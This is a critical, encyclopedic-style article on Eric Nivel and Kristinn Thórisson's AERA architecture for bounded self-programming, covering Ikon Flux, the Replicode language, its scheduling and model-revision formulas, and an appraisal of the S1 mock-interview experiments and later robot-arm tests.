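# Eric Nivel on bounded recursive self-improvement and the AERA architecture

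## Eric Nivel's work and the problem he set out to solve

Eric Nivel is an artificial-intelligence researcher who, with Kristinn R. Thórisson of Reykjavik University, designed AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. AERA is a design for software that learns by continually writing and deleting small pieces of its own code. Nivel is known mainly for the claim, made in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), that a machine built on this design can keep improving itself after it leaves the laboratory, "within the boundaries imposed by its designers". The paper also reports a prototype that learned to take part in live spoken dialogue by watching people.

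Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements to itself help it make further improvements. A chess program that gets stronger with every game does not qualify if its way of learning stays the same. According to the short history in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, reserved the term for changes that increase a system's ability to improve, rather than its performance on a task. The same history begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in intelligence. Nivel came to the subject from control engineering, and in 2013 he and his co-authors did not discuss runaway growth.

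Nivel and colleagues had in mind controllers for robots, cars, power grids and industrial plants. They argued that an engineer can build a good controller if someone can describe in advance the environment and the ways of doing the job in it. The method fails if the environment changes after delivery or is too complicated to specify, or if the machine runs short of time and memory and has to drop some of its work. Their example was tidying a playroom, which five-year-olds do routinely but machines in 2013 could not. Programmers could not write by hand all the knowledge such jobs require, so the machine would have to write most of it.

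The system cannot start from nothing, so its designers supply a seed, a small set of goals, models and commands that lets it begin to act, observe and learn. The programmer writes the seed's top-level goals and constraints, called drives, which every other goal serves. Thórisson (2017), in *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, compares them to the drives to survive and reproduce that evolution gave living things, because they too come from outside the agent, whose designer chooses them to suit its purpose.

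Nivel and colleagues use the term "bounded autonomy" for freedom of action inside such a frame. The limits are the system's mission, the parts of itself that it may never rewrite (such as the management of its motivations), and the finite computing power and incomplete knowledge that any machine has.

### Ikon Flux and the theatre

The public record on Nivel consists mostly of his papers and the affiliations printed on them, with little about his education or the years before Iceland. An online bibliography, *Eric Nivel*, lists at least 15 papers from 2008 to 2022, but it omits three that he co-wrote in 2009.

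The earliest dated work is Ikon Flux, whose development began in 1998. Nivel and Thórisson (2009), in *Self-Programming*, call it a proto-architecture. It consisted of a programming language and an executive (the fixed software that runs the programs), on which engineers could then build particular agents. The new language was meant to make it easy for programs to write programs. Mainstream languages suit human authors, but a program reading source code in one of them would need a formal model of the underlying hardware, operating system and libraries, which nobody has, to work out what the code is for.

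Ikon Flux stores everything in memory as data, including its short programs, so one program can take another as input. Each program carries a pattern. When the executive finds matching objects anywhere in memory, the program either produces new code or adjusts the control values of existing objects. These values set how long an object lasts (its resilience), how strongly it counts as an input, and whether it runs. The executive also records each program run in memory, with the time and resources it used, so that other programs can reason about how past rewriting went.

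To steer the system, Nivel and Thórisson borrowed the notion of a "pregnance" from the mathematician René Thom, who used it for a global internal force such as hunger or fear. The programmer writes a pregnance as a pattern, for instance a state in which hunger is lower than it is now. The executive can then measure how far any object is from satisfying that pattern, as the time along the shortest chain of rewrites from the object to a change in the pregnance. Pavlov's dog illustrates the learning that follows. A system that has often met the bell, then the meat, then salivation can turn that sequence into a new program that goes straight from bell to salivation.

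The one field test came in 2005, when Loki, a system built on version 1.6 of Ikon Flux, ran the stage control for live theatre performances, including J. M. Musial's production of the play *Roma Amor*, which premiered at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie in Paris. Loki was used throughout the production period. It adjusted its reactions under the director's guidance during rehearsals, then ran unsupervised during the shows, handling many kinds of sensors and stage machinery while actors moved about and the script changed. It ran for 20 days in total and held about 300,000 objects on average.

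Nivel and Thórisson concluded that the theory can be implemented, that such a system can adapt in practical real time, and that it is reliable enough to keep its place in a production lasting weeks. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, and the system did its job in front of audiences, which is some evidence for the third. The claim about adaptation is harder to assess because the team, short of money and time, made no formal evaluation. There is no comparison with a conventional controller and no measure of how much of Loki's behaviour came from code it had written itself. The team did measure speed, and found that rewriting got faster in step with the number of processors, but that the network connecting the computers severely limited the load the system could take.

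The seed, which they then called the bootstrap segment, included hand-written programs for building larger structures, such as stable functions, out of many small ones. They acknowledged that the problem of doing this in a general and deterministic way was still "unsolved".

### A definition of autonomy

In 2007, Reykjavik University issued Nivel's technical report on a second version of Ikon Flux. He worked at the university's Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA), as did Thórisson, and in 2008 the two published a paper with G. R. Jonsdottir on how a machine might learn to take turns in conversation. *Self-Programming*, presented at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI roughly as broad as human intelligence), gave a definition based on the experience with Ikon Flux.

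Nivel and Thórisson thought engineers used the word "autonomous" too loosely. If an alien stood in front of a Mars rover, people on Earth would probably notice, but the rover would carry on as before, and engineers would have to upload new software to change its mission. Such a machine has behavioural autonomy, meaning that it selects and tunes goals and behaviours that programmers coded by hand, within categories they also coded by hand. Nivel and Thórisson wanted structural autonomy, where the machine rebuilds its own goals and behaviours as its internal structure changes. A structurally autonomous rover would look for facts in general and could write itself a new mission about the alien, within the limits of its energy, hardware and time.

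The definition has two conditions. The first, operational closure, which they adapted from the biologist Francisco Varela, means that the system's own running produces and maintains its parts, much as a living cell keeps making its own components. In software the parts are programs, so planning amounts to writing a program and learning amounts to improving one. But a system could rewrite itself forever to no purpose, and a computer, unlike an organism, doesn't have to keep itself alive. The second condition, semantic closure, therefore requires the system to observe and control its own rewriting in light of its goals, using descriptions of its programs that it can read and that the same rewriting keeps producing. Four years later, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* kept both conditions but described semantic closure more simply, as self-organisation with a purpose.

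Self-programming realises the two closures and needs three categories of code. C1 holds programs that act on the world or on other programs. C2 holds models of how the programs and the things in the world behave, along with the goals that give the models their context. C3 holds past, present and expected states. On the rover, C1 would include the routine that aims the camera and any routine that writes a better aiming routine. A model in C2 would predict what the camera will show after a turn, and the resulting pictures would go into C3.

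Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed the strictest test for whether a machine should change its own code. His Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such a proof needs axioms describing the whole problem and the machine itself, including its processor and operating system. Nivel and Thórisson thought this far out of reach for formal engineering. Real hardware was too complex and varied, and it changed so fast that it could only be specified through universal standards, which they estimated take at least two decades to establish. So they gave up provable optimality in favor of a system that could run. Their machine would model its own parts, act on the models and correct them when they proved wrong. For example, it might learn how its sensors normally behave, detect a fault as a departure from that behavior,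 and adapt to the fault as it would to a change in its environment.

That is a sensible engineering choice, but a partial model can approve a bad rewrite, and the system may find this out only by running it. In the journal editorial *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) concede that the ability to reprogram itself, on its own, leaves a system worse off than a conventional one, because its performance can go wrong in more ways. They say that only a strong set of guiding principles can make up for this.

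They also grade self-programming by depth. At level one, a system composes programs from a fixed stock of basic actions. At level two, it can also invent new basic actions. At level three, it can change the principles it uses to do both, which may mean replacing programs its designers gave it. Each higher level makes the system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse.

### HUMANOBS

The European Union funded the HUMANOBS project to try these ideas at scale. According to CORDIS, the EU's public register of research projects, HUMANOBS aimed to build agents that learn social and communicative skills by observing and imitating people. Programming such skills by hand could take decades of person-years. The promised demonstration was a virtual television host that could interview people through speech and gesture and conduct a ten-minute programme, with skills eventually comparable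 to those of an average human host. The plan also included a thorough, formal evaluation, which Loki had lacked.

The project ran from 1 January 2009 to 30 June 2012 and cost €3.11 million, of which the EU contributed €2.03 million, according to *HUMANOBS*, a copy of the register's data. Reykjavik University coordinated the project. The other partners were Communicative Machines, a company in Dunfermline, Scotland; Italy's national research council; the University of Palermo; the Technical University of Madrid; and SUPSI, a university of applied sciences in southern Switzerland. Schmidhuber joined the work through SUPSI and co-authored the 2013 report, whose method does not use the proofs that his own design requires.

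The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) in Reykjavik names Thórisson as leader of the research group. Nivel's part was the architecture, and he is first author of the project's main design document. *Welcome to AERA*, a page by the system's current developers at OpenAERA, says that he and Thórisson originally conceived and designed AERA.

The television host mattered little to AERA's designers. In their design document, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) write that they took on social communication only because it strains a real-time system. They set response times of half a second to five seconds, roughly the delays of human conversation, on a cluster of at most eight computers. Side studies used the video games Pong, for its timing, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, for imitation and step-by-step decisions.

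The document also gives an idea of how large a seed could be in practice. For each domain, the team wrote starting knowledge by hand, called a Masterplan. The one for the early prototype fills an annex of about twenty pages, roughly twelve of which concern speech. Nivel and colleagues describe the final architecture as completely domain-independent. A long annex is compatible with that, since the architecture is separate from the knowledge loaded into it, but its length does make "a small seed" a relative term.

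### Papers, prizes and later posts

IIIM has funded AERA since 2012, and Thórisson became the institute's director. Nivel's connection with the institute is less clear. *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems With High Levels of Existential Autonomy*, the 2013 conference paper that introduced AERA's programming language, Replicode, lists Thórisson's affiliations as CADIA and IIIM, and Nivel's as CADIA only.

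Most of Nivel's publications in these years appeared at the annual AGI conference. Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* lists a Kurzweil award for a 2012 paper on attention, the problem of choosing what to process when there is more input than computing power. The AGI Conference's *Prizes* page lists another award a year later, the $1,000 Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Idea, for "Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious", with Bas Steunebrink as first author and Nivel as fourth. The paper proposes that an agent with limited resources should have a built-in motive to use them better, and that curiosity follows from this. "Bounded Seed-AGI" (2014) is a conference paper with nearly the same abstract as the 2013 report. "Anytime Bounded Rationality" (2015) is about keeping several plans ready to act on while resources and knowledge vary, and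 "About Understanding" (2016) is the last paper in the series to list Nivel as an author.

Thórisson lists videos and lectures, but they are his own rather than Nivel's. The schedule on IIIM's *AGI-11 Workshop* page lists seven speakers for the institute's workshop on self-programming, held at Google's headquarters in August 2011. Nivel is not among them, although he later co-wrote the 2012 editorial on the same subject. Readers have to get his views from the papers, nearly all of which have several authors.

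By 2022 he had left Reykjavik. *The Road to General Intelligence* (Swan, Nivel and colleagues, 2022) lists his affiliation as NNAISENSE, a company in Lugano, Switzerland, where Steunebrink also worked. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022), a short account of a successor design from later that year, lists all three authors under General Systems Theory. It still cites the 2013 report for the idea that intelligence means acquiring and adapting knowledge to meet goals on time with limited resources.

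## How AERA writes and revises its own code

In *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems with High Levels of Existential Autonomy*, Nivel and Thórisson use "existential autonomy" to mean a system's ability to act without explicit outside help, whether from a teacher or its designer. Such a system will meet situations that nobody planned for, so it must be able to change itself in ways that nobody planned. Because its skills are programs, changing itself this way requires it to write programs.

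Nivel had already rejected mainstream programming languages when designing Ikon Flux, and in 2013 he and Thórisson gave a broader reason for avoiding them. To program itself in a language made for people, a machine would need something close to human understanding, which self-programming was supposed to produce. OpenAERA's *Replicode*, a page by the system's current developers, adds that the language must be simple enough for a system to use before it has learned much, yet flexible enough for its knowledge to keep growing. Language models have since learned to write ordinary code well, but only after training on huge amounts of human writing, so their success doesn't show that a system could do the same from a small seed.

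The closest existing alternative was a 1991 design by Gary Drescher. Nivel and Thórisson decided not to build on it because such a system could not model its own operation or adapt to scarce resources, and its way of controlling rules did not suit parallel work in real time.

### Replicode

AERA's designers created their own language, Replicode, which stores knowledge as models, small executable rules that each link a cause pattern to an effect pattern. All models have the same form because the designers cannot know what kinds of knowledge the system will need. They are small so that the system can test each one quickly and replace it without disturbing much else. *Replicode* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2013), the language's specification, describes its programs as "small, ephemeral and numerous". Programs contain no explicit loops. As in Ikon Flux, each program runs when matching data appears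 and can itself be data for another program.

The system must predict and plan at the same time, since a controller that stops predicting while it plans will fall behind the thing it controls. Replicode uses the same models for both because only predictions give a clean test of knowledge. A plan can fail because the system chose a poor sub-goal, even when the knowledge behind it was sound. The system would therefore have no good way to keep planning rules accurate if they were separate from the predictive ones.

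Each time the executive runs a model, it records the model, its input and its output in memory, as its predecessor did. The system treats these records like any other input, so it can learn models about its own models.

These features give AERA the first three words of its name. "Autocatalytic" refers to the operational closure of the 2009 definition, in which programs produce and replace one another. "Endogenous" means the system's behaviour comes only from its own operation and goals, so an outside operator can instruct it but cannot control it directly. "Reflective" refers to semantic closure, the system's control over its own rewriting.

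The developers at OpenAERA caution that a very small team wrote Replicode and that it is "neither a fully-implemented nor fully-explored approach".

### From an input to an action

AERA's design document gives simple examples of models, which Nivel and colleagues say an early prototype learned by moving its simulated hand at random. One model links the command to grab with the hand being attached to an object. Another is a precondition on the first: the grab works if the hand and the object are in the same place. A third links attachment to position, so that a held object is wherever the hand is.

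Each model has a left pattern for the cause and a right pattern for the effect. In forward chaining, a report from the hand's controller that it has carried out a grab matches the left pattern of the first model. If the precondition holds, the model predicts that the hand will be holding the cube. In backward chaining, a goal of holding the cube matches the right pattern and yields a sub-goal. The hand first needs to be where the cube is, and another model turns that requirement into a command to move. The system can then issue the grab.

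Models connect whenever the output of one matches a pattern in another. Predictions travel up from the sensors, and goals travel down from the drives to the commands. A drive may be something no sensor can detect, such as "keep operating successfully", so the programmer also writes top-level models that tie each drive to an observable event, such as a reward from the owner.

A goal often has several possible sub-goals, some of which may conflict with other goals. The executive therefore marks new sub-goals as simulated and predicts their consequences before acting. In the version that Nivel and Thórisson describe, it spends the first half of a fixed period generating deeper sub-goals and the second half predicting what would happen if the deepest ones succeeded. It drops any sub-goal that would make a more important goal fail, and commits to the best one that remains. A shorter period makes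 the system more responsive, but also more likely to use familiar solutions when a newer one would be more efficient.

### Deciding what to compute first

Each pairing of an input with a program creates a job, and there are usually more jobs than the computer can handle. Nivel and colleagues rank them with a handful of formulas. The first rates a model by its record:

reliability = correct predictions ÷ (total predictions + 1)

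A model that has been right once in one attempt gets 1/2, or 0.50. A model that has been right 90 times in 100 gets 90/101, or 0.89. The added 1 holds back models with little experience. The conference paper on Replicode uses the plain success rate instead, which gives 1.00 to the first model and 0.90 to the second, so that a single lucky guess outranks a long and good record. (Replicode does store the number of trials separately.)

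The likelihood of a prediction or goal is the product of the reliabilities of all the models in the chain that led to it. A chain of the two models above has a likelihood of 0.89 × 0.50, or about 0.45. A chain of ten models, each with a reliability of 0.89, has a likelihood of only about 0.31, so long chains of reasoning produce predictions and goals with a low likelihood unless every model is very reliable.

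Urgency depends on how soon an input's deadline falls compared with the most distant deadline in the system:

urgency = 1 − time left ÷ (longest time left + U)

U is a positive constant that keeps the least urgent input from scoring zero. With 2 seconds left, a longest time of 9 seconds and U set to 1 second, urgency is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. Once a deadline has passed, the time left counts as zero, so urgency in the printed formula is 1, the maximum. But according to the accompanying text, it drops to zero so that the system can cancel the job. The working code presumably handles expired goals separately.

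An input's expected value is its urgency times its likelihood. A sensor reading has a likelihood of 1, so with an urgency of 0.8 its expected value is 0.8. The priority of a prediction job is the input's expected value multiplied by the model's utility, which measures how much the model matters to the system's current goals. To calculate the utility, the system takes the highest expected value among the unmet goals that the model has produced and divides it by the highest such value for any model. If those two values are 0.3 and 0.6, the utility is 0.5 and the job's priority is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

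For a planning job, the input is a goal and the utility comes from the model's predictions. A goal with an urgency of 0.8 and a likelihood of 0.45 has an expected value of 0.36. If the model's predictions are the most valuable in the system, its utility is 1 and the job's priority is also 0.36. The system lowers the value of a goal if it predicts that the desired state is more likely to come about by other means.

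As a result, predictions get computing time when they are relevant to current goals, and goals get it when current predictions suggest that the system can reach them. Attention in AERA comes largely from this ordering of jobs, although the system can also adjust its sensors to seek out particular inputs. The system recalculates priorities frequently and may postpone a job until it is no longer worth doing. When computing power is short, it concentrates on a few important goals. When there is some to spare, it turns to less valuable inputs, from which it may learn something new. Engineers of conventional real-time controllers prove beforehand that every job will run, a guarantee that AERA's designers gave up in favor of best-effort scheduling.

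### Learning from surprise

AERA writes new models when a prediction fails or when a goal succeeds without any model having predicted it. For every goal and prediction, the executive sets up a small program called a pattern extractor, which collects possibly relevant inputs until the deadline. If an existing model predicted the outcome, the extractor stops. Otherwise, it discards the inputs that existing models have used and pairs each remaining input with the surprising event.

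Each pair becomes a candidate model, with the earlier input on the left, the event on the right, and variables in place of particular values. If the surprising event is an object's new position, the extractor looks for an equation that produces it, such as old position plus speed times elapsed time. It may need a second model to supply a missing value. If it can't work out when the predicted event is due, it deletes the candidate, because the system couldn't test it. After a failed prediction, the new model inhibits the old one by predicting that it will fail again in the same circumstances.

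Learning also competes for computing time, and the system gives priority to learning about things it used to predict well but no longer does. It tracks how often each class of prediction comes true and compares the present rate with the best rate so far. If the rate for a class falls from a best of 90% to 70%, the priority of learning about that class is proportional to the drop of 0.2. Drops below a set threshold have no effect.

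Most candidates will be wrong, so the system also needs to remove them. At each prediction's deadline, a monitor checks the outcome and updates the model's reliability. When the reliability falls below a first threshold, the system phases the model out. The model still makes predictions, but they don't affect the models in regular use, and it can return to regular use if its record improves. Below a second, lower threshold, the system deletes it. A separate routine removes the models that have gone unused the longest.

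The reliability formula on its own would make this process slow for models with many trials. A model with 90 successes in 100 trials would have to fail 80 times in a row before its reliability fell below 0.5, even if the world had suddenly changed. Nivel and colleagues therefore based the switch on a temporary score, calculated as if the model had only a fixed number of trials.

Their example of abstraction is a system whose goal is to take a bus to Reykjavik University. It begins with a general model that a bus of any colour, number and licence plate will go there. The first bus it observes making the trip is a yellow number 19 with the plate SX445. The system records these details as a precondition, a circumstance in which the general model is known to work. Then another yellow number 19, with the plate KH203, makes the trip. The two cases differ only in the plate, so the system writes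 a third precondition, "yellow, 19, any plate". Both cases support it, and its reliability is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 2/3.

The system keeps the two narrow preconditions for now. By the same formula, each has a reliability of 1/2, and if plates don't matter, the general one will displace them because they perform poorly or go unused. The system also stops looking for particular plates when it plans. If it still reaches the university, that counts as an unpredicted success, and the system writes a simpler model that mentions only colour and number. Two buses are little evidence for a rule, and because both were yellow, they don't show whether colour matters. The design relies on later evidence to correct such hasty generalisations.

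### Self-monitoring and self-compilation

Besides the records of individual models, the executive reports on how well the system is handling its workload, such as how far jobs overrun their deadlines and what share of them the system cancels. If these figures show that it is overloaded, the system can raise the reliability thresholds so that fewer models run, cut off chains of reasoning earlier, or lower the priority of some drives. A second copy of AERA could make the same adjustments from outside, using the first copy's reports as inputs. Nivel and colleagues write that these functions worked, but that S1, the agent in the interview experiments, did not use them for self-control.

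The same records could let the system speed itself up. If a chain of models keeps giving the same outputs for the same inputs, the system can translate the chain into C++ and compile it into fast machine code. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, compare this to learning to tie shoelaces. A beginner who goes from ten seconds to three has become faster at the same skill without gaining new knowledge. Compiled code is harder to revise, so the system moves the original models to disk and can bring them back if the compiled version starts to go wrong.

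Steunebrink and colleagues present self-compilation as something AERA could already do. In the December 2013 report, Nivel and colleagues still describe it mainly as a plan for the next stage. They expect it to help the system handle larger problems but give no measurements of the gain.

### Limits of the design

The equations inside AERA's models can only be linear, so the system has to approximate a curve with repeated linear steps. This may be good enough for a moving hand, but it is a serious restriction for a design meant to control plants and power grids.

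A deeper problem is that AERA builds all its models on the rule of thumb that "time precedence indicates causality". Nivel and Thórisson say that this rule captured some real causes in their pilot tests but also produces many faulty models, which is why revision matters so much. However, AERA revises models by checking their predictions, and a model can predict well without identifying a cause. A barometer falls before a storm, so a model linking the two would earn a high reliability. If AERA ran that model backwards from a goal of rain, it would derive the subgoal of pushing the needle down. AERA could discover the mistake by trying this and seeing the prediction fail, but not from the model's good predictive record beforehand.

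In that example, a system that observes only the needle and the rain cannot observe the real cause, air pressure. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA has difficulty with hidden causes and with relations such as similarity and equivalence. It also cannot draw analogies, so it depends heavily on observing causes and effects directly.

AERA also lacks curiosity. It learns from unexpected events but does not set up experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. The prototype's random hand movements came from goals that the designers had written, and they did not allow this technique in S1. Steunebrink and colleagues suggest that the system could look for models whose reliability is changing quickly and test them by deliberately producing their causes. In the barometer case, that would mean moving the needle to see what happens.

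Finally, the procedures for learning and planning are fixed. AERA can improve its models, and better models direct its attention to more useful inputs, which helps it learn. But it cannot rewrite the pattern extractor or invent a better rule of thumb for finding causes. In the design document, Nivel and colleagues call this ability meta-learning and leave it for the long term, putting dependability and accuracy for industrial use first.

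## What the interview experiments showed

The main test of AERA was a mock television interview, a modest version of the virtual host promised in HUMANOBS. Nivel and colleagues built an AERA-based agent called S1, let it observe two people talking, and then had it take either person's place. They did this twice, first in a pilot with coloured blocks and then in a longer conversation about recycling.

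### The set-up

The two people, an interviewer and an interviewee, saw each other on screens as avatars across a virtual desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms and moved the avatars almost instantly, while microphones picked up their speech.

S1 received the coordinates of labelled body parts and the output of two speech programs instead of video and raw sound. It therefore had to work out how the parts of a conversation fit together, but not how to recognise a hand, a cube or a word. A Microsoft speech recogniser supplied the words, with times accurate to about a tenth of a second. Prosodica, which Nivel and Thórisson had written earlier, marked where speech started and stopped and tracked the pitch of the voice. AERA's designers allow such specialised components for any job that engineers can define completely in advance.

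The seed contained four commands (move hand, grab, release and point at) and models of their effects. It also contained categories for object type and colour, speech, and each person's role, along with a few top-level goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which counted as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question, however S1 had brought that about. For the second experiment, the team added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking.

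### Experiment 1: moving blocks

The interviewer asked the interviewee to pick up and move three cubes and two spheres, coloured red or blue. The interviewee obeyed without speaking. The requests followed a fixed grammar of about a dozen words, as in "take the cube" and "put it there", and the interviewer pointed to show where "there" was. Two of S1's developers played the roles and improvised the order of events.

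S1 observed them for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns, and then interacted with a person for about 10 minutes. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues report in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (2014) that S1 made no mistakes in either role and never had to restart or correct itself.

S1's seed included instructions for moving its own hand and grabbing things. By observing, S1 learned that an interviewer can have an object moved by asking someone else to move it, that picking up comes before putting down, and that "there" goes with a pointing gesture. It also learned what "it" refers to, helped by AERA's ordering of jobs by priority. S1 took "it" to mean the object involved in its most valuable current goals, which in this game was the one due to be moved next. This is a neat result because nobody had written a rule for pronouns, though the approach suits a game with one object in play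 at a time better than ordinary speech.

### Experiment 2: talking about recycling

The objects were now a can, a glass bottle, a plastic bottle, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube. The interviewer asked what they were made of and about the costs and benefits of recycling them. Both people spoke, using a vocabulary of 100 words and much longer sentences. A typical answer was "Glass is made by melting together several minerals."

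The team gave S1 no grammar and no list of permitted sentences. However, the speech recogniser produced so many false words that they filtered out all but the 100 permitted words. The two speakers also tried to avoid mistakes, and their questions and answers were consistent. S1 needed about 20 hours of observation, or 8,000 turns, and Nivel and colleagues expected that it would have needed much longer if the speakers had used incorrect language. In a test of about 15 minutes, they found no errors in S1's word order, gestures, timing or choice of answers, in either role.

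One episode suggests that S1 had learned more than a routine. The team put a time limit on the interview, and S1 observed the interviewer interrupting the interviewee as the limit approached. When S1 became the interviewer, its human partner deliberately took too long over the first few questions, which S1 had never observed anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and it would miss its goals, so it interrupted without prompting. It had copied interrupting from people, but used it in a new situation because its models linked interrupting to finishing on time. Nivel and colleagues do not say how often they tried this.

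### Comparing the timing of behaviour

To compare S1 with people, the team used t-pattern analysis, a search for sequences of events that recur with similar timing. Trained coders turn a recording into a list of timed events, such as "interviewer asks" or "interviewee looks at the table". Software then searches for pairs in which one event follows another at a similar interval more often than chance would predict. It treats each pair as a single event and searches again, building longer patterns from shorter ones. In one pattern from the human conversation, the interviewer asks a question, looks at the table and looks back up. The interviewee then looks at the table, begins to answer, and looks back at the interviewer.

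The team compared three conditions: two people together, S1 interviewing a person, and a person interviewing S1. In Experiment 2, a question followed by an answer was the most frequent pattern in all three, with similar timing. One pattern of 49 events also occurred in every condition, in the same order and at similar intervals, and covered 77% of the conditions' combined time.

Pairs of people produced more complex patterns than pairs that included S1, which Nivel and colleagues attribute to S1's smaller repertoire of behaviour. S1 also took turns slightly more slowly than people typically do. These differences are hard to reconcile with their statement that the interview went "exactly as in the human-human condition".

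T-patterns capture order and timing, so they can't show whether an answer made sense. Every conversation also included at least one person, who supplied part of the shared rhythm by waiting for S1 to finish or looking up at the right moment. A structured interview produces cycles of questions and answers whoever takes part. The 77% figure is therefore good evidence that S1 kept the conversation flowing, but weaker evidence about what it understood.

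The published statistics are also inconsistent. The stated significance threshold was 0.0005, meaning that chance alone would produce such a pattern less than once in 2,000 tries. The caption to a list of frequent patterns from Experiment 1 repeats this figure, but the rows give 0.005 for two patterns and 0.05 for the other three. The software tries a great many combinations, and at 0.05 about one in twenty accidental ones would pass.

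### How much the error-free tests prove

Nivel and colleagues write that the results show "without doubt" that S1 mastered the communication methods it had observed. The zero errors look less striking given when the team stopped the observation. In the 2013 report, S1 observed until it could accurately predict all the major types of event. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* says that in Experiment 2, S1 observed until it could perform either role without mistakes. Some of the later success was therefore built into the procedure, and how long S1 had to observe is the more informative result.

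The tests were also short. People took a turn about every nine seconds in both experiments, so 15 minutes allows for roughly 100 turns. A system that made mistakes at random in 1% of turns would complete more than a third of such sessions without a mistake. The 2013 report gives the length of the recordings as "tens of minutes each", which would make the test somewhat stronger. The team, which had a clear interest in the outcome, judged errors by inspecting the videos.

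S1's partner in the tests was one of the people it had observed. Nivel and colleagues argue that S1's skills should carry over to a wider audience because the speakers were not actors and did not follow a script. That is plausible, but a test with a stranger would have been easy to arrange and would have settled it. The team also published no count of the sentences S1 composed itself, so it is unclear how many were new. After 8,000 turns about the same six objects, S1 had probably heard a suitable answer to most of the questions.

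The experiments had no baseline either. Nivel and colleagues compare S1's pace with that of Gandalf, an agent Thórisson built in the 1990s, and find S1 closer to human speed. But no other system learned from the same conversations, and nobody tested a simple program that looked up the most similar question and replayed the answer. Such a program might have done well on the recycling questions but would have had more trouble with the interruption, so a series of similar surprises would have been a better test than more ordinary interviewing.

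### Recursive self-improvement or cumulative learning?

Nivel and colleagues consider AERA's learning to be recursive self-improvement, although it relies on experience rather than the proofs a Gödel machine requires. The recursion comes from the loop between learning and attention. With better models, the system directs its limited computing power to the events that matter most to its goals, and it learns more useful models from those events.

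The design contains this loop, but the experiments did not measure its effect. If the loop made a real difference, S1 should have learned faster as its knowledge grew, or an experienced copy should have learned a new task sooner than a fresh one. The team reported only the total observation time for each experiment, with no learning curve. They also describe S1's starting knowledge in Experiment 2 as a seed, without mentioning models learned in Experiment 1, so the second experiment does not show whether the first had helped. S1 also did not use AERA's working functions for adjusting its own operation, which are the part of the architecture closest to improving the way it improves.

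Cumulative learning is a safer description. Thórisson and Talbot (2018), in *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models*, write that such knowledge improves as individual models become more precise and as the models together cover more of the variables in the environment. S1's learning fits this account, since S1 began with a few models of hand movements and ended up able to conduct an interview. But a system can accumulate knowledge this way without getting better at learning, like the chess program that improves with every game.

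Scalability is another open question. Moving from about a dozen words to 100 increased the observation time from 2.5 minutes to 20 hours, a factor of 480. Nivel and colleagues attribute the increase to the far larger number of possible word combinations. Two experiments are too few to establish a trend, and the gestures and the structure of the interview had also become more complex. Still, such a steep increase over such a small range is a concern for a system meant to handle open-ended environments. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that a general claim of bounded self-improvement requires evidence of scalability, which it was too early to provide in 2013.

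### Later tests

*The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of related architectures, notes that the first version of AERA learned only by observation. Since that version, researchers in Reykjavik have worked on agents that learn by acting. In *Causal Reasoning over Probabilistic Uncertainty*, Eberding and Thórisson (2023) combined AERA with standard statistical methods for handling noisy sensors and imprecise motors. Those methods require a mathematical model of the machine being controlled, and AERA can learn that model by observing and intervening.

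Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024), in *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*, addressed AERA's inability to draw analogies. Until then, the system could use a model in a plan only if the situation met all the model's preconditions. They taught a simulated robot arm to grasp a small cube by opening its gripper slightly and a large cube by opening it wide. The arm then had to grasp two spheres and a cylinder, which were new in shape but familiar in size.

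When the goal of holding a large sphere matched the effect of the large-cube model, AERA compared the model's preconditions with the new situation. It dropped the condition that did not fit ("is a cube"), kept the others, and wrote a new version of the model. The confidence in the new version depends on how familiar the situation is:

familiarity = patterns in common ÷ all patterns compared

new confidence = familiarity × confidence in the old model

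Here, three of the four patterns matched, so the familiarity was 0.75. If the old model had a confidence of 1, the new model's confidence would also start at 0.75, then rise or fall depending on whether the grasp worked. The arm learned that size determines the right grip. This was fairly easy to learn because the two cubes used in training had the same shape but different sizes.

For the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Causal Generalization*, supervised by Thórisson, Sheikhlar (2024) added a second grasping task and compared the extended AERA with NARS, Pei Wang's reasoning system, which also assumes limited knowledge and resources. Nivel and colleagues had suggested an experimental comparison of the two systems in 2013. The thesis committee called the results a substantial step towards autonomous systems that can handle unforeseen events, but said that more complex and diverse examples would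 have strengthened the work.

These tests show abilities that S1 lacked, on tasks much simpler than an interview. They do not repeat the interview experiments or measure whether AERA gets better at learning. No tests from 2025 or 2026 and no replications by outside groups have been found. OpenAERA's *Publications* lists mostly papers from Reykjavik and no outside replication, but its newest entries date from 2023 and it omits the robot-arm paper, so an unlisted replication may exist.

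The project's claims have nevertheless become bolder. OpenAERA now describes AERA as the "only implementable / implemented system in existence" for bounded recursive self-improvement, and says it demonstrates cumulative learning of complex tasks in any domain. The interview and the robot arm support the claim about cumulative learning, but only in a few narrow settings. The claim about recursive self-improvement still rests on the design. The developers are more cautious about the engineering in OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, where they write that many of the problems they met in coordinating vast numbers of small processes in real time are "only partially solved".

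## Whether self-improvement of this kind stays bounded

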